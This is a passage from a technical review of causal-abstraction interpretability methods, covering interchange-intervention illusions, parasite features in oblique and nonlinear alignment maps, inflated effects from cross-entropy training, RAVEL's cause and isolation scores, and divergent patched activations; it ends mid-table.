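The direction e₃ passes the correct test, but so does (1, 1, 0)/√2, which Makelov and colleagues built to be misleading. Without rescaling, the misleading direction does even better than e₃.

The test fails here because the second unit is dormant but isn't the row-space part of the direction. The row space of the whole hidden layer must carry x because the output equals x. In GPT-2's name task, the signal can instead bypass the MLP through the residual stream. The example is closer to that case if the first two units are treated as an MLP with output weights (0, 2) and the third as the residual stream. The row-space part of (1, 1)/√2 is then the second unit alone, which is always zero. Swapping along it does nothing, so the test rejects the direction as intended.

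The error doesn't affect the GPT-2 results, because the original code rescaled the vectors. Even without rescaling, a faithful direction with a row-space part of length 0.75 would have kept about 56% of its effect, or 26 of the 46.7 points, which is more than the 13.5 measured.

### What the dispute leaves standing

Another objection is that the effect is small. Wu and colleagues judge success by IIA and read 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, because the model solves the task about 92% of the time. They also show that the logit measure can exaggerate the effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, although the model's behaviour hardly changes.

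That criticism is weaker for the name task, where the logit difference starts at about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. A 46.7% fall in that difference reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change for one direction in one component. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads share the position signal, so a single component may matter without flipping the answer. The reply's own results support this. DAS reached an IIA of 0% on each attention head of layer 8 separately, including the two that earlier work had linked to the signal, and stayed below 20% on those two together. A low IIA at one component is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no part.

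The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 stores name position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, DAS reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP's neuron activations. An experimenter who looked only for a sizeable shift in the logits might have accepted the MLP direction, but requiring a high IIA would have ruled it out.

Whether "illusion" is the right word depends partly on which parts of a network count as real units. Suppose a component has two neurons with activations (x, −x), and later layers read their sum. The two contributions cancel, so the component has no effect. Swapping only the first neuron gives (x', −x) and changes the sum from 0 to x' − x. This looks like an ordinary neuron swap, but the first neuron is an equal mixture of a disconnected direction, (1, −1)/√2, and a dormant one, (1, 1)/√2. The algebra is the same whether the swapped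 direction is misleading or carries one of two real signals that cancel.

Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be a general explanation, because their argument predicts such directions in every MLP between two communicating components. The experiment with random weights supports this view, and the reply doesn't discuss it. Wu and colleagues are more willing to accept that a network can implement several valid algorithms at once. In the three-unit network, for instance, one rotation of the first two units gives contributions of x, −x and x to the output. They suggest aligning more hidden variables at the same time, which can rule out some of the alternatives.

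Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no signal from an earlier component can bypass the swap. This is a sensible precaution but not a guarantee, because the hidden layer of the three-unit network is also a complete bottleneck, and the swap through its dormant unit still gives the right output. The case for the residual stream direction in GPT-2 therefore also depends on the evidence about which heads write to it and which read from it.

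## Learned interventions that join unrelated directions

A one-dimensional oblique swap adds (bᵀδ)a to the base activation h_b, where δ = h_s − h_b. An experimenter who derives a and b from known variables can make both correspond to the same variable. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the output after the swap. The trained b may measure one feature while adding a multiple of a changes another. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature and show that it can occur without a null space or a dormant direction.

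### Making a subject's gender control the verb

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects. The model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". A second model adds one neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, with no outgoing weights. Both models give the same output on every input, but a trained swap can use the added neuron to make gender control the verb.

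For example, let the first coordinate be the new neuron and the second a direction that controls verb number. The model chooses a plural verb when the second coordinate is above 0.5 and a singular verb when it is below −0.5. The man's activation is (−1, −2) and the woman's is (1, −2), so both get a singular verb. With the man as base and the woman as source, δ = (2, 0):

| Swap | Patched activation | Verb |
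|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, −2) | singular |
| Orthogonal, along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | singular |
| Oblique, b = (1, 0) and a = (1, 2) | (1, 2) | plural |

The oblique swap transfers twice the gender difference to the second coordinate. The orthogonal swap can transfer at most half the difference, which is too little here to make the verb plural. If the neuron's values were −5 and 5, however, the orthogonal swap would give (0, 3), and the verb would be plural. A rotation can therefore create the same false connection when the feature it reads is large enough.

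Real models don't need an added neuron, since they often have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects.

### Conditions for a parasite feature

Sutter and colleagues define a discriminative direction as a unit vector p for which pᵀh is above a threshold t_p on every input with the feature and below −t_p on every input without it. They define a steering direction as a unit vector q for which the output shows one behaviour whenever qᵀh is above a threshold t_q and the alternative whenever it is below −t_q.

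Their theorem says that an invertible linear map can join p to q if the two aren't parallel and

gap / spread > (max + t_q) / (2t_p).

Here "spread" is the largest difference along p between two inputs of the same class, "max" is the largest value of |qᵀh|, and "gap" is the smallest distance between |qᵀh| and t_q. The proof constructs the swap directly. If p and q are perpendicular, it uses

b = p and a = p + λq,

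with λ anywhere between the two sides of the condition. The lower limit makes λ large enough for a swap between classes to cross the threshold. The upper limit keeps it small enough that a swap within a class doesn't. If p and q have inner product ρ, the write direction becomes (1 − λρ)p + λq, which keeps bᵀa = 1.

Suppose the gender neuron's magnitude varies between 0.95 and 1.05, and take t_p = 0.9. The spread is 0.1, the gap is 1.5 and the maximum is 2, so the left side is 15 and the right side is 1.39. The value λ = 2 used above lies within these limits.

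A small dataset can meet the condition almost automatically. If its activations are linearly independent, one direction can fit even random labels with no spread, so a linear map can join those labels to any steering direction on these inputs. Testing whether the connection generalises requires new inputs.

The theorem also requires, without stating it, that the network already gives the algorithm's output on ordinary inputs, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. Llama meets this requirement for addition, but no competent model meets it for the gender rule. If both subjects are feminine, the rule predicts a plural verb but the swap leaves the verb singular, so the construction covers every pair except those with two feminine subjects.

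A second theorem covers rotations. Rotations can't amplify a difference, so t_p must exceed max + t_q, and the within-class spreads along p and q must add up to less than twice the gap. The published proof swaps along p − q, which moves activations to the wrong side of the threshold. Swapping along p + q instead fixes the proof, because it moves the base along q by ½(pᵀδ + qᵀδ), which has the required sign.

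### How restricted the trained maps were

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues rotated the whole activation, applied an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates, and swapped only the first coordinate. They describe these maps as marginally more expressive than rotations.

For a one-dimensional swap, though, this class contains every projector that a general invertible matrix can produce. The projector abᵀ involves only the plane containing a and b. A rotation can move that plane onto the first two coordinates, and a 2 × 2 matrix whose first row is b and whose second row is perpendicular to a then gives the projector. The experiments therefore compare orthogonal with oblique projections at rank one, and the oblique projections have twice as many free parameters.

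### The agreement and addition experiments

The main agreement experiment used Pythia-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters. The researchers trained swaps at the subject's last token on 400 pairs and tested them on 50 others. They measured how much a swap raised the log odds of the intended verb form over the original one. The oblique swaps had a strong effect across layers, and a stronger one than the rotations. Two other models gave a less uniform result:

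| Model | Best layer with a rotation | Best layer with an oblique map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A score of 2.83 means the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17. For comparison, a swap trained on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B scored 4.3. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as oblique maps on a rule the model doesn't follow, so requiring an orthogonal projection is not a reliable safeguard.

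For addition, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B on the carry task, which rotations had failed to solve in the MIB benchmark. They trained an oblique map at the last token on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000. It succeeded, with the best result at layer 20. They then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by n instead of 10. For every n from 1 to 10, the swap gave the intended answer at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible addition algorithm uses a carry to change the answer by 7, so success at n = 10 is weak evidence that the swap has found the model's real carry mechanism.

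A third experiment joined the topic of a sentence to its sentiment. The model read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. Swapping the topic between food and entertainment made the intended sentiment about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The test nouns and adjectives were absent from training, so testing on new words did not reveal that the connection was false.

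To see how the swaps worked, the researchers moved test activations to many points in the learned plane and recorded the output. In the addition task, problems with and without a carry formed separate clusters, but both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by 10 in other regions of the plane. For genuine number agreement, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

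This difference suggests a further test: swapping both coordinates of the plane instead of one, so that the base moves to where the source's activation lies. The picture implies that the effect would disappear in the addition task but should remain for number agreement. This test doesn't depend on the angles in the picture, which the 2 × 2 matrix can distort.

### Are the joined directions independent?

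A swap is parasitic only if the network doesn't itself connect the two directions. Sutter and colleagues require the directions to be "causally independent" but define this only informally. They propose two conditions, either of which should usually be sufficient: the features are unrelated in the training data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the decision that the steering direction controls.

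The gender rule clearly meets the data condition, because English verbs don't agree with gender and the unpatched model uses singular verbs for both subjects. The addition task doesn't meet it, since a carry changes the tens digit. The argument for that task therefore depends on what happens inside the network.

The ablation supports independence, since addition at layer 20 hardly needs the learned plane. Removing the plane there lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes gave an average of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points. The researchers caution that language models can compensate for removed components, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model doesn't use them.

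The network may also have used the carry earlier. In the month questions that Feucht and colleagues studied, the same model had already used the starting month at layer 18. If ordinary addition follows a similar order, the carry could still be readable at layer 20 after the network has finished using it. Together, the results are good evidence that this swap is parasitic, but Llama could still have a carry variable in another layer or store one nonlinearly.

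This also differs from the null-space argument of Makelov and colleagues, whose mixture needs one part that later layers ignore and another that ordinary inputs don't activate. A parasite feature needs neither. It can read gender from a direction that the model uses to choose between "he" and "she", and write along a direction that ordinary plural subjects activate. The two directions don't have to be perpendicular. A row-space test can therefore miss the problem, and the patched activation may resemble an ordinary one. Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier illusion as a special case.

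### How the training objective inflates an effect

Training can exaggerate an intervention's effect even when the projection is orthogonal and the site carries the variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz measure this exaggeration by comparing a learned swap with whole-activation patching, which involves no training.

Let g be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation, taken halfway between base and source. To first order, swapping along a unit vector v changes the output by (gᵀv)(vᵀδ), and swapping the whole activation changes it by gᵀδ. Let M be the average of ½(gδᵀ + δgᵀ) over all pairs. Then

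average effect of v = vᵀMv, and
average effect of the whole activation = tr M.

The effect of a single direction can lie anywhere between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so the best direction beats the whole activation whenever the other eigenvalues add up to a negative number. For a single pair, the maximum is

½(gᵀδ + ‖g‖‖δ‖),

which is larger than gᵀδ unless g and δ point in the same direction. At rank k, the largest possible average effect is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues.

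In an example with δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between δ and g has an effect of 1.207, and patching only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the full patch because it adds 0.354 to the second coordinate, on which base and source agree, not because it isolates the variable more cleanly.

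If all pairs share one gradient direction at an angle θ to the average change, the best direction exceeds the whole activation by a factor of

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

Replacing an activation's component along either the average change or the gradient has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole activation. Only a direction that mixes the two has a larger effect. Training with cross-entropy favours such mixtures because the loss keeps falling as the intended token becomes more probable.

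This formula applies to orthogonal swaps. An oblique swap has a first-order effect of (gᵀa)(bᵀδ), which has no upper limit when the only constraint is bᵀa = 1. In the gender example, g = (0, 1) and δ = (2, 0), so an orthogonal swap has an effect of at most 1. An oblique swap with b = (1, 0) and a = (1, λ) has an effect of 2λ.

### The measured excess

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested the last layer's activation at the last token, where whole-activation patching reproduces the source's output exactly. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-activation patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model.

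They then changed only the loss, to the squared difference between the swap's effect and the effect of replacing the whole input. From the same starting directions, the median result was within 3.0% of the whole activation's effect. This is strong evidence that the original loss caused most of the excess. Increasing the rank to between 2 and 64 didn't remove the excess.

The tests inside the network covered 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six smaller models. Cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 of these sites, by a median of 0.14 of the effect of replacing the whole input. At 4,300 sites, the learned swap had an effect even though whole-activation patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with patching another region of the sentence. Most of these learned-swap effects were small, with a median of 0.04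 of the total effect, but they could still mislead an experimenter about where the network uses a variable.

Much of the excess inside the network came from changes in attention. Holding attention weights at their base-run values removed 58% of the excess, while whole-activation patching kept 90% of its effect under the same constraint. A learned direction can make later tokens attend more strongly to the patched site than a whole-activation swap does.

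The excess also affects published rankings. In CausalGym, the median score of DAS was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-activation patching at each model size. CausalGym's released code mixes up the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of its 29 tasks. On the other ten tasks, DAS still scored higher than whole-activation patching in all 90 comparisons.

IIA can't rise above 100%, so it can miss the excess. In 317 of the 1,103 last-layer cases, both methods were right on every test pair even though DAS had the larger effect. On held-out prompts about cities and other entities, the excess remained in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could produce an excess. It often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction, but the learned swap then usually had a much weaker effect too.

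Whole-activation patching is a good reference for these tasks because the predicted output is the source's own answer. It is less suitable for the carry, where the predicted output differs from the source's answer. Patching the whole activation could also score low because it carries over a second feature that opposes the target. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation for number agreement with pairs that used the same noun in singular and plural. The excess hardly changed, so the different nouns in the original pairs didn't cause it.

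### What confinement to observed differences guarantees

One possible safeguard is to require the learned direction to lie in a subspace U that contains every observed difference between base and source. Swapping all of U is then the same as patching the whole activation. If every difference lies along one line, U has one dimension, and the learned swap can't have a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

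With two or more dimensions, confinement narrows the range of possible effects but doesn't change their sum, so some excess can remain. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two pairs, one with δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1) and the other with δ = (0, 1) and g = (0, 0). Both coordinates vary in the data, so confinement excludes nothing in this plane, and the best direction has 1.207 times the average effect of the whole activation.

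The data therefore determine what confinement can prevent. If the gender dataset contains only singular subjects and they differ only in the gender coordinate, U excludes the number direction, and no swap inside U can change the verb. Adding plural subjects makes number vary too, so U then contains both directions and training can join them again.

Confinement also reduces the excess for a reason unrelated to meaning, which is that a small subspace contains little of the gradient. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate this for an 8-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional activation. One dimension follows the average change and the other seven are random. The table shows the largest possible effect relative to the whole activation:

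| Angle between gradient and average change | Any direction | Direction in the 8-dimensional subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.50 | 1.003 |
| 80° | 3.38 | 1.03 |
| 85° | 6.24 | 1.10 |

Seven random dimensions are enough to remove most of the excess. An experimenter who finds less inflation in a carefully chosen subspace should therefore compare that subspace with a random one of the same size that also contains the average change.

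### Unrestricted nonlinear maps

A nonlinear alignment map uses an invertible function Φ instead of the matrix, and the swap still replaces some coordinates of Φ(h). Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such maps can align almost any network with any algorithm for the same task.

The proof makes five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite texts.
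- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some activation in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Intuitively, Φ can work like a lookup table because an activation identifies its input. Φ can put the value of each hypothesised variable in separate coordinates, and map each new combination of values to an activation that makes the network give the predicted output. It can do this even if the network did not compute those variables separately.

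Training can find such maps in practice. The 2025 study tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing between two names. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% even on randomly initialised models. They also aligned the two smallest models with the algorithm, although those models never learned the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, even before the model began to solve the task at about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained.

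On the hierarchical equality task, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. Nonlinear maps removed this difference, so their results no longer showed where the variables were easy to manipulate. With random networks, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80%. One algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute the 50% result to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

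The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that training will find it from limited data or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. However, the high held-out scores on random networks show that a map working on new inputs isn't enough to show that the network has learned the algorithm.

### Comparing rotations, linear maps and nonlinear maps

Restricting the search to rotations can miss a variable that the network uses. In the earlier example of two variables 60° apart, no orthogonal swap could produce the target activation.

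Other variables may not be linear. Suppose a network stores one variable as the length of a two-dimensional vector and another as its angle. Copying the length 10 from the source (0, 10) into the base (3, 4) should give (6, 8). The source minus the base is (−3, 6), but the required change is (3, 4). For the base (5, 0) and the same source, the difference is (−5, 10), which points in the same direction as before, but the required change is (5, 0). A matrix always maps parallel differences to parallel changes, so no single matrix can make both swaps. Swapping the length in polar coordinates gives the exact result in both cases. Both papers by Sutter and colleagues cite studies that report nonlinear representations in trained networks. The 2026 paper recommends flexible maps when simple ones fail, with checks for false connections.

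| Class of maps | What the map can join | What high held-out IIA shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations | Two directions, if the difference it reads is large enough | Some direction varies between inputs and changes the output, but it may be a mixture |
| Invertible linear maps | Any linearly readable feature and any steering direction that meet the separation condition | The site contains a readable feature and a way to steer the output |
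| Unrestricted nonlinear maps | Almost any distinction between inputs and any output the layer can produce | Very little about which algorithm the network uses |

If a probe can read a two-valued variable and a steering vector can change the output, success with a linear map adds little evidence. The theorem on parasite features constructs its swap from just the probe's direction and the steering vector. Success with a rotation is somewhat stronger evidence because the same direction has to both read the variable and change the output without amplification, but the GPT-2 Medium result shows that this can happen by accident.

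When rotations fail and an oblique map succeeds, the variables may overlap, or the map may have joined unrelated directions. The learned write direction helps to distinguish these cases, because in a correct swap it should match the direction in which activations change when only the target variable changes. In the 60° example, both directions are u₁. In the gender example, the activations change along (1, 0) but the swap writes along (1, 2), and the cosine between these directions is 0.45.

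For nonlinear maps, the most useful controls are networks and algorithms that should fail. The experimenter can train the same map on a randomly initialised network, or on a deliberately wrong algorithm such as a carry that adds 7. If the IIA of these controls is as high as in the original experiment, the original result doesn't support the hypothesised algorithm.

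## Measuring leakage and reporting the result

The checks below reveal what else a successful swap copies from the source, which random networks and deliberately wrong algorithms don't. The easiest check comes first because a faulty projection makes every later result hard to interpret.

### Checking the projector and its angle

If A holds the write directions and B the read directions, P = ABᵀ satisfies P² = P whenever BᵀA = I, so an experimenter only has to check a k × k matrix. The multiplication should use 32-bit numbers, because the 16-bit formats many language models run in can cause errors of a few parts in a thousand. A larger discrepancy usually means the columns overlap or a soft mask never reached 0 and 1. Applying the swap twice with the same source tests the code as well as the matrix, because the second application should change nothing.

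The next number to compute is the smallest angle θ between the range and the kernel. If Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases for the spans of A and B, then

sin θ = smallest singular value of Q_BᵀQ_A.

A small angle θ means the swap can greatly amplify noise, since the largest amplification is 1/sin θ. It can also be a sign of a suspicious connection. For example, the oblique swap that made gender control the verb, with b = (1, 0) and a = (1, 2), has an angle of only 27°, although the gender and number directions in that example are perpendicular.

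### Swapping the complement

A complement swap replaces everything that the original swap would have kept:

h' = h_b + (I − P)(h_s − h_b).

If P captures the whole variable, the target should now keep its base value. In the addition example, with the base 27 + 64 and the source 18 + 11, the ordinary swap should give 81. The complement swap should combine the base's carry with everything else from the source and give 39, provided all other information about the sum passes through the site. If the answer is 29, the carry has moved too, so P has missed at least part of it. The rank may be too small, or the network may keep a second copy of the carry in other directions.

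To first order, the effects of an activation's orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole activation (Tanyel and Ayvaz). This also holds for oblique parts, because Pδ + (I − P)δ = δ. If swapping one part has 80% of the effect of swapping the whole activation, swapping its complement should therefore have about 20%.

The sum can fail when later layers respond nonlinearly. Suppose two neurons both store a variable that is 0 or 1, and later layers use the larger of the two values. Swapping either neuron is enough to change the variable from 0 to 1, but changing it from 1 to 0 requires swapping both. Testing both directions reveals the second copy, while testing only one could suggest that a single neuron has the full effect or no effect.

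At some sites, this check is redundant if the test set contains every pair in both directions. The patched activation above equals h_s + P(h_b − h_s), which is the ordinary swap with base and source exchanged. At the last layer's last token, the output depends only on this activation, so the two experiments give the same output. At a single token in a middle layer, they differ because the rest of the run still comes from the original base.

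A large subspace passes the complement test easily, and in the extreme case, P = I, there is nothing left to replace. The test detects subspaces that contain too little, so the experimenter also needs a test for subspaces that contain too much.

### Changing a second variable in the source

For this test, the base and source have the same value of the target but differ in other ways. The base 27 + 64 and the source 38 + 45 both have a carry, so moving only the carry should leave the answer at 91. If the answer changes, the swap has copied something besides the carry. A related test uses two sources that should have the same effect. Both 18 + 11 and 52 + 30 lack a carry, so either should turn 91 into 81.

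The patched activations from two such sources differ by P(h_s1 − h_s2). Before running the rest of the network, an experimenter can compare the length of this vector with the typical length of P(h_s − h_b). A ratio near zero means the patched activation hardly depends on the second variable. If the ratio is large, the experimenter needs a behavioural test, because the difference might have no effect on later layers.

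This test checks only the read condition, because a swap that reads correctly writes nothing when the target is unchanged. To find write leakage, the experimenter has to change the target and query the network about a different variable.

It's also useful to change the second variable in the base, because changing it only in the source can miss a failure. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, then changed the option labels without retraining. With lowercase labels in both prompts, every learned subspace moved the position correctly on 100% of pairs. When the source had digit labels and the base had the original ones, this still worked in 92.4% to 95.8% of pairs. But when the base had digit labels, the output followed the source in only 45.3% to 49.3% of pairs, even though the model answered 95.0% of such questions correctly.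 The subspace therefore stores position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but with digit labels in the base, the model's answer doesn't depend on that subspace alone.

### Probing the patched activation

A swap can change a second variable without changing the answer to the question in the prompt. To detect this, the experimenter trains a probe to predict the second variable from ordinary activations, then applies it to the patched ones. The probe's prediction should still match the base input. For a linear probe with weight vector r, the swap shifts the probe's score by rᵀPδ, which can be computed without running the model again. Probing at a later layer shows whether the leaked information is still present there.

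If the second variable correlates with the target in the training data, the probe may rely on the target and indicate a change in the second variable that never happened, so the training data should balance the two. The probe must also work on new entities, not just new sentences about the training entities. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B to predict the attributes of cities, verbs and other entities. On new sentences about the same entities, accuracy was at least 0.99 for every attribute. On new entities, it fell to 0.78 for a city's country, 0.13 for its longitude and 0.00 for a verb's past tense. A probe can memorise the entities it was trained on, and it would then respond to a change of entity, not specifically to a change of longitude.

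### Comparing the swap with the whole activation

Whole-activation patching is the reference for inflated effects and also a way to test the code. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if two prompts have the same number of tokens, copying every token's activation at one layer from the source prompt to the other must reproduce the source's output exactly. A difference larger than rounding error points to a bug, such as misaligned tokens.

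The equality doesn't hold for a single token. In one of their examples, two film reviews differ in two words, and patching either word at layer 2 moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. Patching part of a layer can also move the output too far. In Pythia-410M, copying the activations at the adjective and verb at layer 14 had 120.3% of the effect of replacing the whole input, and copying them at layer 15 had 121.7%. A swap should therefore be compared with patching the whole activation at the same tokens and layer, not with replacing the input.

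An effect above that reference needs to be checked with the previous section's tests for inflated effects. Even when the effect is close to the reference, a failed second-variable test means the subspace may be too large.

### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

RAVEL scores whether a swap also changes other variables. Its entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. Suppose the target is a city's continent, the base city is Paris and the source sentence is "Tokyo is a large city". After the swap, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

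The benchmark measures the two requirements separately. Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the source entity's value. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the model keeps the base entity's value, averaged over the other attributes. The combined score is

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso).

Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues also introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a cross-entropy term for each attribute that should stay the same:

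L = L_Cause + average of L_Iso over the other attributes.

Both methods make the same orthogonal swap, so the extra term changes only which subspace training finds. The experiments used the residual stream of Llama-2-7B at the entity's last token. One test set contained new entities, and the other contained new prompt templates for familiar entities. The table gives the average Disentangle score in percent:

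| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarially trained linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask over neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These are single-run results on a model from 2023, so they are mainly of historical interest. The table also lacks a needed baseline, a swap with P = 0. This swap keeps every base answer, so its Iso equals the model's ordinary accuracy, which was 94.3% to 97.1% depending on the entity type. Even with a Cause of zero, its Disentangle score would be 47% to 49%, so a score of 50% is close to what an experimenter gets by leaving the activation unchanged. Principal components scored below this baseline, and SAE features scored about the same as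 it.

The separate scores are more informative. For new cities, the figures were as follows:

| Target attribute | DAS, Cause | DAS, Iso | Multi-task DAS, Cause | Multi-task DAS, Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
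| Timezone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Average | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

For cities, multi-task DAS gained 38 points of isolation and lost 16 points of Cause, which is a good exchange. For new verbs, training for isolation produced a swap that had almost no effect. Multi-task DAS reached an Iso of 90.2, but its Cause was only 8.8, and its average of 49.5 was lower than the 51.8 of ordinary DAS. Its past-tense subspace changed the past tense in only 1.2% of cases, compared with 92.0% for ordinary DAS.

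Choosing the rank involves the same trade-off. Huang and colleagues varied the number of replaced dimensions from about 1% to about half of the total. Larger subspaces generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores.

Iso can be low even when the projection doesn't leak. A city's country determines its continent, so if the network computes the continent from the country in a later layer, a perfect swap of the country should change both. Huang and colleagues found that some pairs, such as country and language, stayed entangled even with multi-task training, which they regard as possible evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. For the country subspace, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. They interpret the rise as attributes gradually separating, but it could also mean that the network had finished using the country to compute other attributes. The hypothesised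 algorithm should therefore specify which variables depend on the target, and the isolation score should include only the others.

Multi-task DAS also trains on the same attributes that the benchmark uses to measure isolation, although the test entities or templates are new. A stricter check would leave one attribute out of training and test isolation on it.

### Cause and isolation since 2025

Later work has kept the two scores, mostly to evaluate sparse autoencoders. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports Cause and isolation both separately and combined. Some competing autoencoders matched or exceeded AdaptiveK's combined score, but only with more than 1,000 features active at once. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that discourages an autoencoder from splitting one concept over several features, and reports that the average of Cause and isolation stayed comparable to the baseline. The separate values would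 have been more useful, because the average can stay the same while one score rises and the other falls.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the multi-task loss to train a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, and selects layer 14 as the best site. Swapping the subspace should change the answer about language while preserving the answers about continent and timezone. Language and continent were also separable in the 2024 experiments, but country, which was hard to separate from language, isn't among the preserved attributes.

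Muratore and Mathis combine both requirements in one rule. If the base prompt asks about the target attribute, the model should adopt the source's answer probabilities, and otherwise it should keep its own. On RAVEL, their method did worse than DAS for every model and attribute they measured, but better than the other published methods in all but one case. They attribute the gap to the model spreading its probability over many possible answers, which makes its own predictions a poor training target.

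### When patched activations look unnatural

These tests detect changes in known variables. A swap can also create an activation unlike the network's natural activations, which are those it computes on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues call such activations divergent, and prove that they are almost unavoidable when an experimenter swaps individual coordinates. Every possible coordinate swap between natural activations gives another natural activation only if the set of natural activations includes every combination of the values that each coordinate takes. If the set is also convex, it must be an axis-aligned box.

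For example, suppose the only natural activations of two neurons are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping the first neuron's value between them gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), neither of which occurs naturally.

To measure divergence, Grant and colleagues mainly used the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), the average distance that points in one cloud must travel to turn it into another. In the example the EMD is 1, because each patched point is 1 away from either natural point. Two samples of natural activations always differ somewhat, so the comparison needs the EMD between them as a baseline. The EMD between patched and natural activations exceeded that baseline for all three methods the researchers tested, which were adding a difference of means, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS.

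Whether divergence matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues consider divergence harmless to a claim about a group of layers if the unnatural part of the activation doesn't change that group's output. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. In their example, a network has three ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is positive. The third unit is zero on all natural inputs. Adding the difference of class means to one class-B activation raises the third unit to 0.5 and leaves the others at zero. The network then outputs A because of a unit that no real member of class A activates.

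To support this reading, Grant and colleagues project the patched activation onto the set of averages of natural class-A activations, after which the network no longer answers A. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the projected point is the midpoint of the two class-A activations, and the network doesn't put that midpoint in class A either, since its score is zero. The projection also removes the answer A for the other class-B activation, where the added vector works through a unit that class A normally uses. The projection therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, although checking which units are active does.

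Divergence can also cause a dormant change, one that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context value c that contributes to a third answer, C. After the intervention, the network answers A when c is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the intervention, c would have to exceed 1.25 to produce C. (Grant and colleagues give this threshold as 1, but class B's constant score of 0.25 raises it.) An experiment that uses only values of c below 0.75 would miss the change.

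They also propose a test for harmlessness. It fits a small linear subspace to the natural activations nearest to the patched one and finds v, the part of the patched activation outside that subspace. It then adds v to many natural activations and checks whether the output changes by more than a chosen tolerance. The test can still miss a dormant change if the test set lacks the context in which that change affects the output.

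### Training for more natural activations

Their correction adds a target for the activation itself. For each swap, they find natural activations with the variable values that the patched activation should have, and average them to get a vector h_CL. The added loss is

L_CL = ½‖h' − h_CL‖² − ½cos(h', h_CL),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. On the price-range task from the Alpaca experiment, a small weight on this loss lowered the EMD while maintaining IIA.

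A second experiment used artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Here the researchers trained with either the usual behavioural loss or a version of L_CL that covers only the variables' own subspaces:

| Training loss | EMD in the meaningful dimensions | IIA |
|---|---|---|
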